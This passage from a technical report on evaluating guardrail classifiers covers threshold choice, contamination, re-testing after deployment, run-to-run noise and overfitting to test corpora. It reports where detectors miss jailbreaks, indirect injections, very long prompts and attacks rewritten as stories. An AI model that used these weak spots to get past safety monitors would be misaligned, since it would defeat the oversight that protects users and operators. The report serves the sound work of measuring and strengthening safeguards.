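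The threshold with the highest F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. On the deepset dataset, F1 was 8 points lower at a threshold of 0.5 than at the best threshold, a loss that re-tuning could recover. On jayavibhav, the difference was less than one point even though accuracy was only 69%, so the problem there was that the scores didn't reliably rank inputs that should be flagged above those that shouldn't.

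The largest gain from re-tuning, 17 points on BIPIA, a dataset of instructions planted in documents, probably comes from flagging nearly every prompt. The best threshold there is only 0.01, and because 95% of the prompts are malicious, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.98. The area under the ROC curve is 0.655, which indicates that the guardrail often fails to score malicious prompts above benign ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

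Leaving out one dataset can be too easy a test if a similar one remains. Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of plainly harmful requests. Accuracy on them averaged 71.1% when he left them out one at a time, but fell to 44.6% when he left out both together. He also found exact duplicates among the benign datasets, 10.5% by his count. Leaving out one of those datasets doesn't remove its copies from the others, so the benign results may overstate accuracy.

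### Does one threshold work everywhere?

Fomin's main comparison uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, so it doesn't test whether a carefully chosen threshold transfers. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), whose evaluation Biswas cites as a model for his own frozen thresholds, addresses this more directly. Goehausen and Sousa criticize published tests that tune a new threshold for every dataset or don't disclose the one they used. They score a detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks, choose the single threshold with the highest F1 at a false-positive rate of no more than 1%, and apply it to every benchmark.

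Using one threshold for all 16 benchmarks tests whether a single setting suits them all, and prevents a detector from looking good through 16 separate adjustments. But the threshold is chosen using all 16, so the procedure doesn't test whether it would suit a new benchmark. To test that, Goehausen and Sousa add leave-one-dataset-out testing and a check of how well thresholds transfer.

Buyers of released detectors face a related problem because each detector comes with its own default threshold. Fomin ran four of these detectors on his collection. Indirect injections are instructions planted in material that the AI reads, such as emails.

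| Released detector | Plainly harmful requests detected | Jailbreaks detected | Indirect injections detected | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |

Some of these numbers reflect what each product is for. ProtectAI v2 looks for injections, so its developers may have intended it to ignore plainly harmful requests, but that doesn't explain its 8.0% on injections. Deepset v2 flags nearly everything, and without its results at other thresholds we can't tell whether a stricter one would make it useful. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for injection detectors, does not compare error rates between detectors it tuned and ones it ran at their default thresholds, because the difference may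 come from the thresholds alone.

Fomin avoids this difficulty by setting his probe to the same false-positive rate as each rival. At a 3.0% false-positive rate, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and Llama Guard caught 27.4%. These figures exclude injections in tool results, which Llama Guard can't process. Fomin writes in his summary that the probe also beats Prompt Guard on indirect injections, but in his own results, at a 0.4% false-positive rate, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard caught 37.3%.

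### Choosing thresholds on a different distribution

A developer can routinely set thresholds on data from a different source than the test data. Kramár and colleagues did this for their Gemini probes to avoid tuning the thresholds to the test distribution. The prompts changed from non-coding in the validation set to coding in the test set, which also included known jailbreaks and prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, neither of which appeared in the validation set. They chose thresholds that minimized a weighted average of the validation error rates, counting false positives on ordinary prompts ten times as much as misses.

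The very long prompts exposed the largest failures.

| Probe | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

The attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, which can dilute a short harmful passage. MultiMax adds up the highest token scores from several parts of the probe, and a longer text has more chances to contain a high score. Both probes looked fine on ordinary short prompts, so a test without long prompts would have missed these problems.

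In both failures one error rate is zero and the other is very high, as a misplaced threshold would produce. The paper gives no re-tuned results for long prompts, so the guardrail may also have ranked those prompts poorly. If it ranked them well, the operator could easily fix the problem by setting a separate threshold for long prompts, since prompt length is known.

A threshold chosen on short prompts worked on long ones once the probe used rolling attention, which computes the weighted average over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave similar error rates but cost 22 times as much.

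The rolling probe was worse at detecting new attacks. It missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks and 42.5% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Benign traffic was the same in both cases, so moving the threshold to catch more of the rewritten attacks would add false positives.

### Prompts the classifier has already seen

A classifier can also do worse on new data because its training data included the old test prompts, a problem called contamination. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young sometimes writes this drop of 57.2 percentage points as "57.2%", but the relative drop is 63%.

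Accuracy exaggerates the drop for some other models, because about 500 of the public prompts were benign and only 10 of the new ones were. Young's totals are detailed enough to work out approximate detection rates:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection, public prompts | Detection, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
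| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard detected far fewer of the new attacks. But Llama Guard 3 detected about as few of the new attacks as of the old ones, and its accuracy fell 26 points almost entirely because there were too few benign prompts.

Young suggests judging guards mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that measure, losing 6.5 points, but its accuracy was only 56.2% to begin with. The measure can favor inaccurate guards, since one that guessed at random would lose nothing.

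He acknowledges that he can't prove contamination. The new prompts also differ in kind, since he wrote them to disguise harmful aims as business or research. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to access a company's vendor database, a request that some policies would allow. He also recorded only each model's verdict, so we can't tell whether Qwen3Guard's scores for the missed attacks were just under its threshold or far below it.

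*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme drop. ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on the paper's 50 synthetic prompts and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The paper says that the synthetic prompts overlap with public data and that JailbreakBench was unseen. It takes the drop as evidence of memorization, but it doesn't measure the overlap. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are mostly plain requests for harmful content, which ProtectAI v2 also never flagged in Fomin's test, so the detector may have failed because it wasn't designed to catch them.

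The 0.000 is also the F1 at one threshold. It can't be the best F1 across all thresholds, as the paper presents it, because half the prompts are harmful and flagging everything would give 0.667. The detector's area of 0.600 on JailbreakBench means it ranked prompts only slightly better than guessing. Re-tuning the threshold would raise its F1 without making it a good detector.

GuardNet, the team's own detector, had an F1 of 0.92 on the 50 synthetic prompts at the threshold that worked best on them. On JailbreakBench, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.714. The area under the curve also fell from 0.947 to 0.747, so GuardNet ranked those prompts less accurately.

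Neither Young nor Neves and colleagues can separate contamination from distribution shift, because their new prompts were both unseen and different in kind from the original ones. To separate the two, a team needs a third set of prompts, written after the classifier's training ended but to the same instructions as the originals.

| Invented example: detection at a threshold of 0.7 | If the classifier had seen the test prompts | If the attacks changed in kind |
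|---|---|---|
| Original test prompts | 80% | 80% |
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | 60% | 79% |
| Fresh prompts of a different kind | 58% | 55% |

A drop between the first two rows suggests contamination, and a drop between the last two suggests distribution shift. A team with access to the training data can also search it for copies and near-copies of the test prompts. Biswas searched for near-copies across three of his datasets and found none, but this search couldn't show what data the released detectors were trained on.

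Fomin trained his own probes, so he knew which prompts they had seen. The area under the curve was 0.997 on unseen prompts from datasets used in training, as high as in his random splits, and fell to 0.912 only when the whole dataset was new to the probes. The drop in his experiment therefore came from distribution shift, though near-copies within a dataset may have made the unseen prompts too easy.

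## Re-running the evaluation and comparing the runs

A test result describes one version of a guardrail, on one corpus, on one date. OpenAI evaluated its moderation classifier on datasets available at its release on September 26, 2024, and warns in *Omni moderation information for developers* that the evaluations don't cover more recent datasets or models.

The invented service is in the same position. At launch, a threshold of 0.7 gave 80% detection and 0.2% false positives. To find out whether those rates still hold, the team has to run the evaluation again. If the rates differ, the team has to work out whether the guardrail has changed or the difference is only chance.

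### What can change after launch

| What changes | Event that should trigger a re-run | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | A new version, retraining or reworded instructions | Score the same corpus again before switching over |
| The hosting | A new provider, new software or a compressed copy of the model | Score the same corpus again and look for shifted scores |
| The main model | A new version or new standing instructions | Collect new responses to the same prompts, label them and score them |
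| The policy | A rewritten rule | Relabel the affected items, then recount |
| The users | A launch in a new country, language or product, or an unexplained move in the flag rate | Label a fresh sample of benign prompts |
| The attacks | A jailbreak that gets through, or a newly published technique | Collect fresh attacks, including that kind |

If the guardrail uses a linear probe, a new main model requires a newly trained probe, because the probe's weights apply to only one model's activations. A separate prompt classifier keeps working as before, but a more capable main model can make each miss more harmful, which can justify a lower threshold. After a policy change, if the classifier doesn't read the policy, the team can relabel the items and recount from saved scores without running the classifier again.

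Even an update that improves a classifier can make an existing threshold unsuitable. OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation says that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies relying on the scores "may need recalibration over time". An earlier upgrade, described in OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, changed what the scores meant by calibrating them to reflect how likely the content is to match a category.

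If an update to the invented classifier lowered its scores, so that items that had scored 0.9 now scored 0.7, a threshold left at 0.7 would flag only what a threshold of 0.9 flagged before. Detection would fall from 80% to 60% until the team re-tuned the threshold.

The operator might not know that an update has happened. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists both "omni-moderation-latest" and the dated "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" as model names. The sample reply in the documentation gives only the "latest" name, so a log of such replies wouldn't show which version produced a score. Requesting a dated version, where one exists, avoids the problem. A team can also rescore a few hundred saved prompts every day and compare the raw scores with the previous day's. This needs no labels, and it can reveal a shift too small to change any verdict.

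### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. One is to plan regular reassessments, because safeguards that are strong enough at launch may not remain so as new jailbreaks develop. In the last step, the developer has to justify the claim that the safeguards will continue to meet their requirements, which a launch test alone can't show. The institute's summary of the steps doesn't specify how often to reassess.

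The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't give one either. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers for NIST and held workshops with more than 250 participants. They call repeated testing after deployment necessary, but list its timing as an open question. Participants asked whether events or the calendar should determine when to re-test, and one reviewed paper raises the questions of what should trigger a re-evaluation and when re-evaluation should stop. The triggers in the table above are therefore based on how guardrails work, and no official standard prescribes them.

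Re-running the evaluation only after specific events isn't enough, because users can change gradually without one. A team can choose how often to re-run it partly by estimating the harm from discovering a problem late. If the hypothetical service's false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.3%, it would produce about 1,000 extra false flags a day. A team that checked every three months could accumulate about 90,000 of them before noticing.

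### Changing one thing at a time

In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) describe a system that automatically tests each new version of a model before developers adopt it. The test set stays fixed while the model changes, so any difference in results comes from the model. They note that detecting drift requires the reverse, testing a single model on new test sets over time.

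A team that changes both at once can't tell which change caused the difference.

| Invented example: detection rate | January corpus | July corpus |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 80% | 70% |
| July version | 85% | 76% |

The July version is better than the January version on both corpora, but the attacks have become harder to detect. If the team tested the January version only in January and the July version only in July, it would see detection fall from 80% to 76% and might blame the update. Running the January version on the July corpus as well would show that the harder attacks caused the drop. The team has to do this while the January version is still available, and the provider of a hosted classifier may withdraw it.

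The team also has to collect the July corpus from the same kinds of source and with the same labelling instructions as the January one. Otherwise it could mistake stricter annotators for a change in users. If the team keeps the old corpus instead, the results become less trustworthy once developers start using them to guide their choices.

### Noise between identical runs

Running an unchanged system twice can give different results. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a response classifier may receive a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token.

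Some variation remains even at temperature zero. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the batch affects which low-level routines it uses. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a different routine can change the last digits of a result. If two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ.

Several recent papers measure this noise, mostly in chatbots' refusals and in AI graders, which are language models that judge other models' answers:

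- *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often models switched between refusing and complying. The average rate was 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one. Judging each prompt from a single response misclassified 7.6% of prompts.
- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four small open models harmful and benign requests, some disguised with look-alike characters, and measured how much more often each model refused the harmful ones. Re-running the same condition moved that gap by one to six percentage points.
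- *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that AI graders comparing two answers changed some of their votes between runs at temperature zero. It names batching as a cause and advises repeating and averaging the runs.
- *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes an AI grader that scored identical answers three times. For most models, the average scores hardly moved.

The steady averages in *MTMCS-Bench* are consistent with the other findings, because an average can stay the same while individual verdicts flip in both directions. A team that checks only the overall false-positive rate could miss many of these flips.

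These percentages probably don't carry over to guardrail classifiers. If 1% of verdicts flipped on the invented corpus, the verdicts on 100 benign prompts would change, five times the number the classifier flags at a threshold of 0.7. A classifier that computes a score directly, without writing any text, should vary much less between runs, since rounding can flip a verdict only when the score is very close to the threshold. A guard that writes out its reasoning first is more likely to change its verdict, because a different line of reasoning can lead to a confident opposite verdict.

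A team can measure the noise in its evaluation by repeating it with nothing changed and comparing the verdicts prompt by prompt. Suppose the invented classifier flags 20 benign prompts on Monday and 21 on Thursday, with four newly flagged and three no longer flagged. Seven verdicts changed without an update, so an update that changed only seven would be no more disruptive than a repeat. The team should run the repeats on different days, because two runs in the same hour may use the same server, which could affect both in the same way.

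A response classifier needs two checks. Rescoring the same saved responses measures noise in the classifier, while scoring newly generated responses measures noise from both the classifier and the main model.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI bodies, recommends running each item several times. Averaging the runs reduces noise, but running 10,000 prompts five times gives no extra information about prompts outside that set.

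### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

Suppose the example classifier's developer releases a new version, and the team runs it on the same 10,000 benign prompts with the threshold still at 0.7. The old version flagged 20 of them, and the new one flags 30.

| Invented example: benign prompts | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flagged | 12 | 8 | 20 |
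| Old version passed | 18 | 9,962 | 9,980 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate has risen by half, from 0.2% to 0.3%. McNemar's test checks whether such a rise could be chance. It ignores the 9,974 prompts on which the versions agree and looks only at the 26 on which they differ. If neither version had a higher false-positive rate overall, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 is:

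$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{26}\binom{26}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{26} \approx 0.08$$

At the usual 0.05 significance level, the team can't clearly distinguish a 50% rise from chance. If the classifier gives the same scores every time, the 26 changes are real for those prompts, but the team doesn't know whether other benign prompts would show the same imbalance.

The totals of 20 and 30 don't determine the result. It also depends on how many verdicts changed.

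| Invented example: newly flagged | No longer flagged | Rise in false positives | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 to 30 | 0.002 |
| 18 | 8 | 20 to 30 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 to 30 | 0.20 |

If the new version had kept all the old flags and added ten, the rise would be clear. If it had flagged 30 entirely different prompts, the evidence would be about as weak as a comparison of two separate samples. Reusing the corpus helps when the two versions give the same result on most prompts, because the peculiarities of those prompts then don't affect the comparison.

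McNemar's test can't reach a p-value of 0.05 unless at least six verdicts change. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, two models differed on seven of 100 prompts, all in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.016. In another, five differences gave 0.06, the lowest p-value that five differences can produce.

A p of 0.08 doesn't show that the new version is safe to adopt. The data are compatible with anything from about 100 fewer false flags a day to roughly 1,850 more. If a team approved every update without a significant rise, most updates tested on a small corpus would pass, because almost no rise is significant there. It is better to decide beforehand how large a rise would be unacceptable, then check whether the data rule it out. To detect a rise as large as the one observed four times in five, the team would need roughly twice as many benign prompts.

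The team may care more about staying within its 0.2% false-positive limit than about the change between versions. A version with a true rate of 0.2% would flag 30 or more of 10,000 benign prompts only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably over the limit, even though it isn't clearly worse than the old one. The comparison between versions is less conclusive because the old version's rate is also uncertain, whereas the limit is fixed.

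Detection needs the same comparison. Suppose the new version catches 35 harmful prompts that the old one missed and misses 15 that the old one caught. Detection rises from 80% to 82% (p = 0.007). On live traffic, the update would add about 20 catches and 1,000 false flags a day, or 50 false flags for each extra catch. Lowering the old version's threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 80 false flags for each extra catch, so the update may be the better way to improve detection.

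The team can also read all 26 changed benign prompts, which takes a few minutes. If most of the 18 new flags concern one subject, such as medication doses, people who ask about that subject face a larger rise in false positives than the average.

### The cost of looking often

Each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. If the team tests a fresh sample every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

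$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

Even within a single re-run, a team that tests 20 attack families separately at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent.

Someone has to investigate each false alarm, and a team that investigates too many may stop taking alarms seriously. But every method of reducing false alarms delays the discovery of real changes. Suppose the team labels 10,000 fresh benign prompts each week and counts the false positives. At the intended rate of 0.2%, it expects 20 a week.

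| Invented example: weekly rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average wait if the rate rises to 0.25% | Average wait if it rises to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 28 or more | 94% | 3 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| Alarm at 36 or more | 4% | 45 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Alarm at 34 or more | 13% | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Cumulative sum | About 13% | 7–8 weeks | 3 weeks |

An alarm set at 28 has a false-alarm rate of just over 5% each week. Setting it at 36 applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% across the year's 52 checks, leaving each with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year under 5%, but a rise to 0.25% would take most of a year to detect on average.

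More data can compensate for the correction. Renggli and colleagues calculate that estimating one model's accuracy to within one percentage point, with a 0.01% chance of error, takes about 46,000 labelled examples. Dividing that chance among 32 models raises the number to about 63,000, only 38% more. The calculation assumes that developers don't see the results and adapt their next model to them.

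The alarm at 34 is a standard control chart. Factories use these charts to monitor production, and an alarm goes off when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its expected value. This one would give a false alarm about once every seven years. Because it checks each week separately, it responds slowly to a small, lasting rise.

The cumulative sum chart adds up evidence from week to week. Each week, the team adds the number of false positives to a running total and subtracts 22.4, a figure between the 20 it expects and the 25 it wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, the team resets it to zero. If it reaches 18.5, the alarm sounds. A single week with 25 false positives looks ordinary, but eight such weeks in a row raise the total from zero to 20.8. The chart detects small rises much faster than the simple one, with about the same rate of false alarms.

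Another kind of test stays valid however often the team looks and whenever it decides to stop. The team calculates how much better a false-positive rate of 0.3% explains the data than 0.2% does, and multiplies the weekly results together. With x false positives in a week, the approximate factor is:

$$1.5^{x} \times e^{-10}$$

If the true rate is 0.2% or less, this product doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore set the alarm at 20 and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life. If the rate is 0.3% from the first week, the alarm comes after a little over two weeks on average.

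The test is slow to detect a change that comes late. Each quiet week shrinks the product, and after half a year of them, a rate of 0.3% would need about another 24 weeks to bring the product back up to 20. A cumulative sum avoids this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee. The test that is valid at any time therefore suits a question with a clear start, such as whether a newly released version is over budget, because the team can check every batch of labels and stop paying for more as soon as the answer is clear. For indefinite monitoring, a cumulative sum is usually the better choice.

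These guarantees hold only if the team picks the rule before seeing the data. NAAIMES calls it best practice to write down and approve the experiments before testing begins.

### Records that make runs comparable

When NIST asked for comments on its draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in 2026, it acknowledged that consistent practices for reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES lists what to record. Its guide mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes safeguard testing, but most of the list also applies to guardrails. The table adds the threshold, the policy and the raw scores to that list.

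| Record | What the team can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Classifier's dated version, provider and settings | Tell an update from drift |
| Threshold, and the method for combining token scores | Explain why the same scores led to different verdicts |
| Corpus version, labels and policy version | Separate a change in the system from a change in the rules |
| Raw score for every item | Compare runs item by item, or recount at another threshold |
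| Main model's version, instructions and saved responses | Test the response classifier on identical text |
| AI grader's version, instructions and verdicts | Rule out a change in the grading |
| Version of the evaluation code, date and number of repeats | Reproduce the run or estimate its noise |
| Purpose of the run | Keep debugging runs out of the comparison |

A team that saved only the total, 20 false positives in 10,000, couldn't fill in the table of agreements and disagreements. It would have to treat the two runs as separate samples, which would raise the p-value for an increase to 30 false positives from 0.08 to about 0.20.

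Saved responses matter most when an AI grader changes. NAAIMES advises using the same graders and scoring criteria for every run, but a provider can withdraw a grader at any time. If the team has kept the old responses, it can have the new grader score both sets. Without them, it can't tell whether a difference between the runs comes from the guardrail or the grader.

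## How a threshold becomes overfitted to a fixed test corpus

Reusing the same test corpus makes runs comparable, but if a team repeatedly uses the results to guide later choices, it can fit those choices to the particular prompts in the corpus. Scores on the corpus can then rise without a matching improvement on new prompts of the same kind. This is adaptive overfitting, and it can happen without any distribution shift.

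### Choosing and scoring a threshold on the same examples

Even a single test run can overfit a threshold slightly. In any finite set, some harmful prompts score unusually high and some benign ones unusually low by chance. A team that tries every threshold and reports the best result has partly fitted its threshold to these chance scores.

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff*, measured the effect for medical tests, whose cutoffs researchers often choose by maximizing the Youden index. They simulated patients for whom the best cutoff had a true sensitivity (detection rate) of 84% and a true specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears) of 84%. When they chose and scored the cutoff on the same patients, the typical estimate of each was about 90% with 40 patients and 86% with 200.

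The bias fell from six points to two when the sample grew fivefold. At that rate, it would be about half a point with 2,000 patients, so it should hardly matter for a single threshold chosen this way on the invented corpus of 11,000 prompts.

*Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimate* (2021) repeats the exercise with a questionnaire that screens for depression around childbirth. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples of each size from a database of 13,255 people. The best cutoff in the full database was 11.

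| People in the sample | Range of cutoffs chosen | Samples that chose 11 | Average overestimate of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 to 17 | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 200 | 6 to 16 | 35% | 4.2 points |
| 500 | 6 to 14 | 53% | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 8 to 13 | 71% | 1.4 points |

Specificity was off by only about one point, in the other direction. Sensitivity was probably further off because few of the people had depression, so it was estimated from a small group. Guardrail corpora often have fewer harmful prompts than benign ones, and in those corpora the detection rate is the least trustworthy figure.

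The error is easier to overlook when the team sets the threshold to meet a false-positive budget. If it chooses a threshold that 20 of 10,000 benign prompts exceed, the measured rate on those prompts is 0.2% whatever the true rate is, so the measurement is not evidence that the guardrail will stay within budget on new prompts.

### Two guardrail papers that tuned on test data

Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by weighted average, choosing for each pair the weight that let the fewest attacks through on their red-team test set. The chosen combination can't do worse on that set than either classifier alone, because the options include giving one classifier all the weight. Part of its measured advantage therefore comes from choosing the weight on the test set.

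That part is probably small. The researchers tuned one number using thousands of exchanges, set the thresholds on separate data, and found that for their strongest pair, equal weights did almost as well as the best weights. The shadow deployment and new red-teaming of the final system then provided evidence from outside the old test set.

Neves and colleagues had much less data. On their 50 synthetic prompts, GuardNet's F1 was 0.77 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65, the threshold they adopted. They warn that tuning a threshold on the final test set makes results look too good. But they rank eight models on the 200 JailbreakBench prompts by the best F1 each achieved at any threshold tried on those same prompts. GuardNet's F1 of 0.714 in that ranking comes from a threshold of 0.80 rather than the adopted 0.65.

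That score puts GuardNet third, just ahead of deepset-deberta at 0.701. In the simulations by Leeflang and colleagues, choosing a cutoff on 200 examples added about two points, so a gap of 1.3 points is too small to rank the two detectors. The comparison is also uneven, because ProtectAI v2 and two other models have a "best" F1 below 0.667, the score a detector would get by flagging everything.

### The tuning loop

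Teams usually run the evaluation, read the failures, adjust something and run it again, keeping the change if the score improves. Each step is sensible and many of the gains may be real, but a team can also keep a change that raised the score on this corpus only by chance.

Suppose a team tries 50 variants of its classifier on 500 harmful prompts, and every variant truly detects 90% of such prompts. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The best of 50 independent scores averages about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, or close to 93%. On 500 new prompts, the same variant would average 90%. With 10 variants the best score would be about 92%, and with 1,000 about 94%.

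Choosing the best of many variants distorts low false-positive rates more, relative to their size, than high ones. If 50 variants all have a true rate of 0.2% and the team tests them on 10,000 benign prompts, the lowest count will be about 11 false positives instead of the expected 20. The variant with that count will appear to have nearly halved the false-positive rate, even though its true rate is the same as the others'.

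These figures assume that the variants make independent errors. Real variants usually share most of their errors, which reduces the effect. If any two variants' results on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.8, the best of the 50 detection scores would be just over 91%.

Choosing the best-scoring configuration is riskier when the test set is small. Abdulkadir's automatic search compared 48 configurations on 50 malware requests each. If the true success rate of such requests had been 40% under every configuration, with independent errors, the best configuration would still have shown a rate of about 25% by chance.

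So far the team has used only the scores. It can also read the failed prompts and change the guardrail in response, which may improve the guardrail or overfit it to the corpus. Suppose the team writes an exception for each of the 20 benign prompts flagged at a threshold of 0.7, worded so narrowly that it matches almost nothing else. The next run shows no false positives, and the rule of three would put the true rate below 0.03%. But on live traffic, the guardrail still wrongly flags nearly 2,000 messages a day. The rule of three fails here because it holds only if nobody has used the test prompts to change the guardrail.

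A broader exception, such as one for all questions about medication doses, would also help users whose prompts aren't in the corpus. But it might let through more harmful questions, and the corpus may contain too few of those for a test to detect the increase.

### Why adaptive choices can do more damage

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give the standard theoretical limits on these errors. If a team fixes k variants before seeing any results on n test examples, the largest gap between a measured rate and the true one is of the order of:

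$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

If each choice may depend on earlier results, the gap can be as large as the order of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

The first grows slowly because large errors are very rare, so trying many more variants increases the largest error only a little. This is why going from 50 to 1,000 variants added only about a point in the example above.

A simple construction produces the larger error. It starts with a test set of 1,000 items, half of them harmful, and k classifiers that label every item by tossing a coin. Some classifiers will be right 51% of the time and others 49%. The construction reverses all the verdicts of any classifier that scored below 50%, then labels each item by majority vote of the whole group.

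| Coin-toss classifiers | Test accuracy of the best one | Test accuracy of the majority vote | True accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

The vote combines the chance advantages of all the classifiers, whereas picking the best one keeps only its own. After the reversals, each classifier has a small edge on these particular items, about 1/√n. Across k classifiers the edges add up to about k/√n votes, but the random variation in the vote grows only as √k. The ratio of the combined edge to the random variation is therefore about √(k/n).

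The construction is artificial, but Mania and colleagues point out that it resembles the ordinary practice of building an ensemble from selected models. In a small example of this practice, Neves and colleagues built GuardNet by averaging three components from a series of earlier versions, one of which they valued for catching every jailbreak on their reference benchmark.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show the same effect with a procedure that looks careful. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 random features each and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could truly beat 50% accuracy. They trained on half the examples and held out the rest. A simulated analyst kept only the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 with the strongest training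 correlations. The resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on both halves.

The training and held-out results agreed because the held-out half had helped to choose the features, so their agreement was less reassuring than it would normally be. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part, would not solve the problem if the analyst used it to check the features.

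They also relate the risk to how much the analyst has learned about the test data. If b bits can describe all the earlier results, the chance of a misleading outcome rises by a factor of at most 2^b. A count of false positives among 10,000 prompts has 10,001 possible values, so it reveals at most about 13 bits. A list of which 20 prompts failed can reveal about 205 bits. The √(k/n) limit assumes that the team sees only overall scores, so it doesn't cover a team that reads the prompts that failed. That team needed only one run and 20 narrow exceptions to reach a perfect false-positive score.

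### A single threshold has little room to overfit

Moving one threshold gives far less room to fit the test corpus than adding exceptions does. A threshold only splits the prompts at one point in their ranking by score, so on 1,000 benign prompts it can produce at most 1,001 different sets of flags, while arbitrary rules could produce any of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the error at all thresholds at once. With m benign prompts and a probability of at least 1−δ, the measured false-positive rate is within this distance of the true rate at every threshold:

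$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Chen and colleagues show that when a threshold is set for a target false-positive rate on 1,000 fresh benign prompts, its actual rate will exceed the target by at most 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single threshold fixed in advance, gives the same figure, so searching through every threshold does not loosen the bound.

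A margin of 4.3 points is still large beside a 1% budget, since a threshold with a measured rate of 1% could have a true rate as high as 5.3%. With 10,000 prompts the margin is 1.4 points, and reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 460,000 prompts. The inequality is loose at low rates because it must also hold for thresholds that flag about half of the prompts, where chance variation is greatest.

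The rank-based calculation used earlier to set thresholds gives a more precise estimate. With 1,000 benign prompts, a 1% target and the average rule, the true false-positive rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 19 calibration sets in 20. That range is wide for a 1% target, but almost all of it comes from the sample size rather than the search for a threshold.

All of this assumes that the benign prompts had no influence on the classifier that scores them. Chen and colleagues exclude reuse of the same data and adaptive tuning from their analysis. If a team fixed 50 versions of a classifier in advance and tried every threshold on each, the DKW margin would rise only from 4.3 to 6.2 points. That calculation would no longer apply if the team designed each version after reading the previous version's mistakes.

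### Adjustments with more freedom

The simplest step beyond a single threshold is to set one for each type of harm. If the invented corpus has 20 families of attack, each threshold depends on only 50 harmful prompts. Judging by the medical simulations, choosing and scoring a threshold on the same small set could inflate its measured detection rate by a few percentage points. Averaging over the 20 families doesn't remove this bias, because it tends to be upward in every family.

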